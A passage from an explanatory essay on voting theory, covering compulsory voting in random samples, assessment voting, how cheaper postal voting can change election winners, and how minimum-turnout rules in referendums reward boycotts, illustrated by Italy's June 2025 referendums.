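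These difficulties disappear if the people in the sample have to vote, as jurors do. The sample also no longer needs to be so small. Condorcet's original calculation applies, so 1,001 people are enough if A has 55 percent support, and about ten thousand if she has 51 percent. Requiring a few thousand people to vote therefore gives nearly the same result as requiring millions to, except in extremely close races. Compulsory voting works on both readings of "better", as long as more than half of the whole electorate favours the better candidate.

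### Letting a random group vote first

Limiting an election to a random sample deprives everyone else of a vote. Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada (2019), in *The Effect of Handicaps on Turnout for Large Electorates*, study a procedure called assessment voting that avoids this. A randomly chosen group votes first, with voting either compulsory or subsidised, and the organisers publish the result. Everyone else can then vote or abstain, and the candidate with the most votes across both rounds wins.

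If the first group is large enough, nobody votes in the second round. Suppose that A is d votes ahead and that voting costs everyone c, as a fraction of the value of winning. A's supporters have no reason to vote if B's supporters stay home. One of B's supporters can change the result only if the others bring him level or leave him one vote behind. If people decide independently, the probability of any particular outcome of this kind is at most about 1/√(2πd), whatever the turnout rate. Voting is therefore not worth its cost if

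$$d>\frac{1}{2\pi c^2}$$

With c = 0.01, a lead of about 1,600 votes is enough. If A has 55 percent support, a first group of 20,000 voters gives her an expected lead of 2,000 with a standard deviation of 141, so her lead is large enough with probability of about 0.998. The required lead doesn't depend on the size of the electorate, so in a country of 20 million voters, one in a thousand would have to vote.

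Gersbach and colleagues suggest trying this in Switzerland, where citizens voted on ten national initiatives in 2018 alone. The population could form ten representative groups, each of which would vote first on one initiative. Everyone would keep the right to vote on all ten.

The first group has to be large enough, though. A small lead can discourage the leader's supporters more than their opponents. In one equilibrium where A leads by five votes after the first round and the voting cost is about 0.17, only B's supporters vote in the second round, and A wins with probability 0.47.

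People who vote out of duty are a more serious problem in a large electorate. The procedure still helps if their net vote is equally likely to favour either candidate, but often it won't be. In the earlier example with a million people and 60 percent support for A, she had 24,000 core voters and B had 32,000. A first group of 20,000 would put A about 4,000 votes ahead, but the remaining core voters would favour B by about 7,800 votes in the second round, so B would win. To prevent this, the first group would need about 39,000 people, and that number grows in proportion to the electorate. A binding random sample doesn't have this weakness, because only the people sampled can vote.

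### Does cheaper voting close the gap?

Most governments would rather make voting easier than make it compulsory. Easier voting helps A if her supporters are the ones who find voting difficult, but the same reform can affect people's other reasons for voting.

In Patricia Funk's 2010 study of Swiss postal voting, which Kaplow and Kominers cite, lower costs and weaker social pressure largely offset each other. To see how such a reform could change the winner, suppose that 55 percent of people favour A. The net benefit of voting is normally distributed, with a mean of 2 euros and a standard deviation of 10 on both sides. A's supporters live mostly in villages, where neighbours notice who goes to the polls, and B's live mostly in cities. Postal voting saves everyone 3 euros' worth of trouble, but it also removes 5 euros' worth of social reward for A's supporters and 1 euro's worth for B's:

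| | Turnout of A's side | Turnout of B's side | Overall turnout | A's share of the ballots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before postal voting | 58% | 58% | 58% | 55% |
| After postal voting | 50% | 66% | 57% | 48% |

Turnout falls by only one point, but A goes from winning to losing.

Hodler, Luechinger and Stutzer (2015) dispute the view that Swiss postal voting had little effect on turnout. They found that it raised turnout, that voters became less educated and less informed on average, and that welfare spending fell by 4 to 7 percent. The fall in spending is surprising if one expects less-educated voters to push for more welfare. They argue that poorly informed voters are easier for campaigns to sway, so politicians give more attention to the lobbies that fund campaigns.

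Reducing voting costs can also raise the chance of an upset before lowering it. In the model of *Free riders and Underdogs*, an unrepresentative result is most likely, at 35 percent, when voting costs are moderate. Some of each side's supporters then vote and others stay home, and the underdog effect can give both sides an equal chance of winning. In the model, the United States has fairly low voting costs, so reducing them further should help the majority. In a country with much higher costs, a modest reduction could hurt the majority.

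### Rules that reward staying home

Some countries try to protect the majority by declaring a referendum invalid if too few people vote. Opponents of a proposal can then try to defeat it either by outvoting its supporters or by staying home to keep turnout too low.

Suppose that 55 percent of the electorate supports a proposal, 45 percent opposes it, and the required turnout is 50 percent. If 60 percent of each side votes, 33 percent of the electorate votes yes and 27 percent votes no. Turnout is 60 percent, and the proposal passes. If the opponents all stay home, turnout drops to 33 percent and the proposal fails. For it to pass without them, 91 percent of supporters would have to vote. A partial boycott can also defeat the proposal. If 11 of the 27 percentage points of no voters stay home, turnout is 49 percent.

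On the preference reading, the jury theorem clearly fails, and a larger electorate doesn't help. The votes cast favour the proposal by a wide margin, but everyone who stays home counts as an opponent under the rule. The boycott also undermines the secret ballot, because if opponents stay home, anyone who goes to the polling station is probably a supporter.

In *Quorum and Turnout in Referenda* (2010), Helios Herrera and Andrea Mattozzi found that a minimum-turnout requirement can depress turnout so much that expected turnout exceeds the required level only if there is no requirement. In the example, turnout likewise falls from 60 percent without the rule to 33 percent with it.

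Italy held five referendums in June 2025, four on labour law and one on reducing the residence requirement for citizenship from ten years to five. They needed turnout above 50 percent. Parties in Giorgia Meloni's governing coalition encouraged people to abstain, and only about 30 percent took part. Large majorities of those who voted supported all five proposals, including about 65 percent for the citizenship proposal, but none passed.

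These results don't show that the boycott defeated a majority. Only about a fifth of the electorate voted for the citizenship proposal, and nobody knows how many of the absentees opposed it and how many weren't interested. But opponents who voted gained nothing by voting, since a larger turnout could only have helped the proposal pass.

Herrera and Mattozzi conclude that the required turnout should be less than half the turnout the government hopes for. In the example, supporters could meet a 30 percent requirement on their own, so a boycott would fail and opponents would have to vote to win. Requiring a minimum number of yes votes has much the same effect as requiring a minimum turnout, because when all opponents stay home, every vote cast is a yes.
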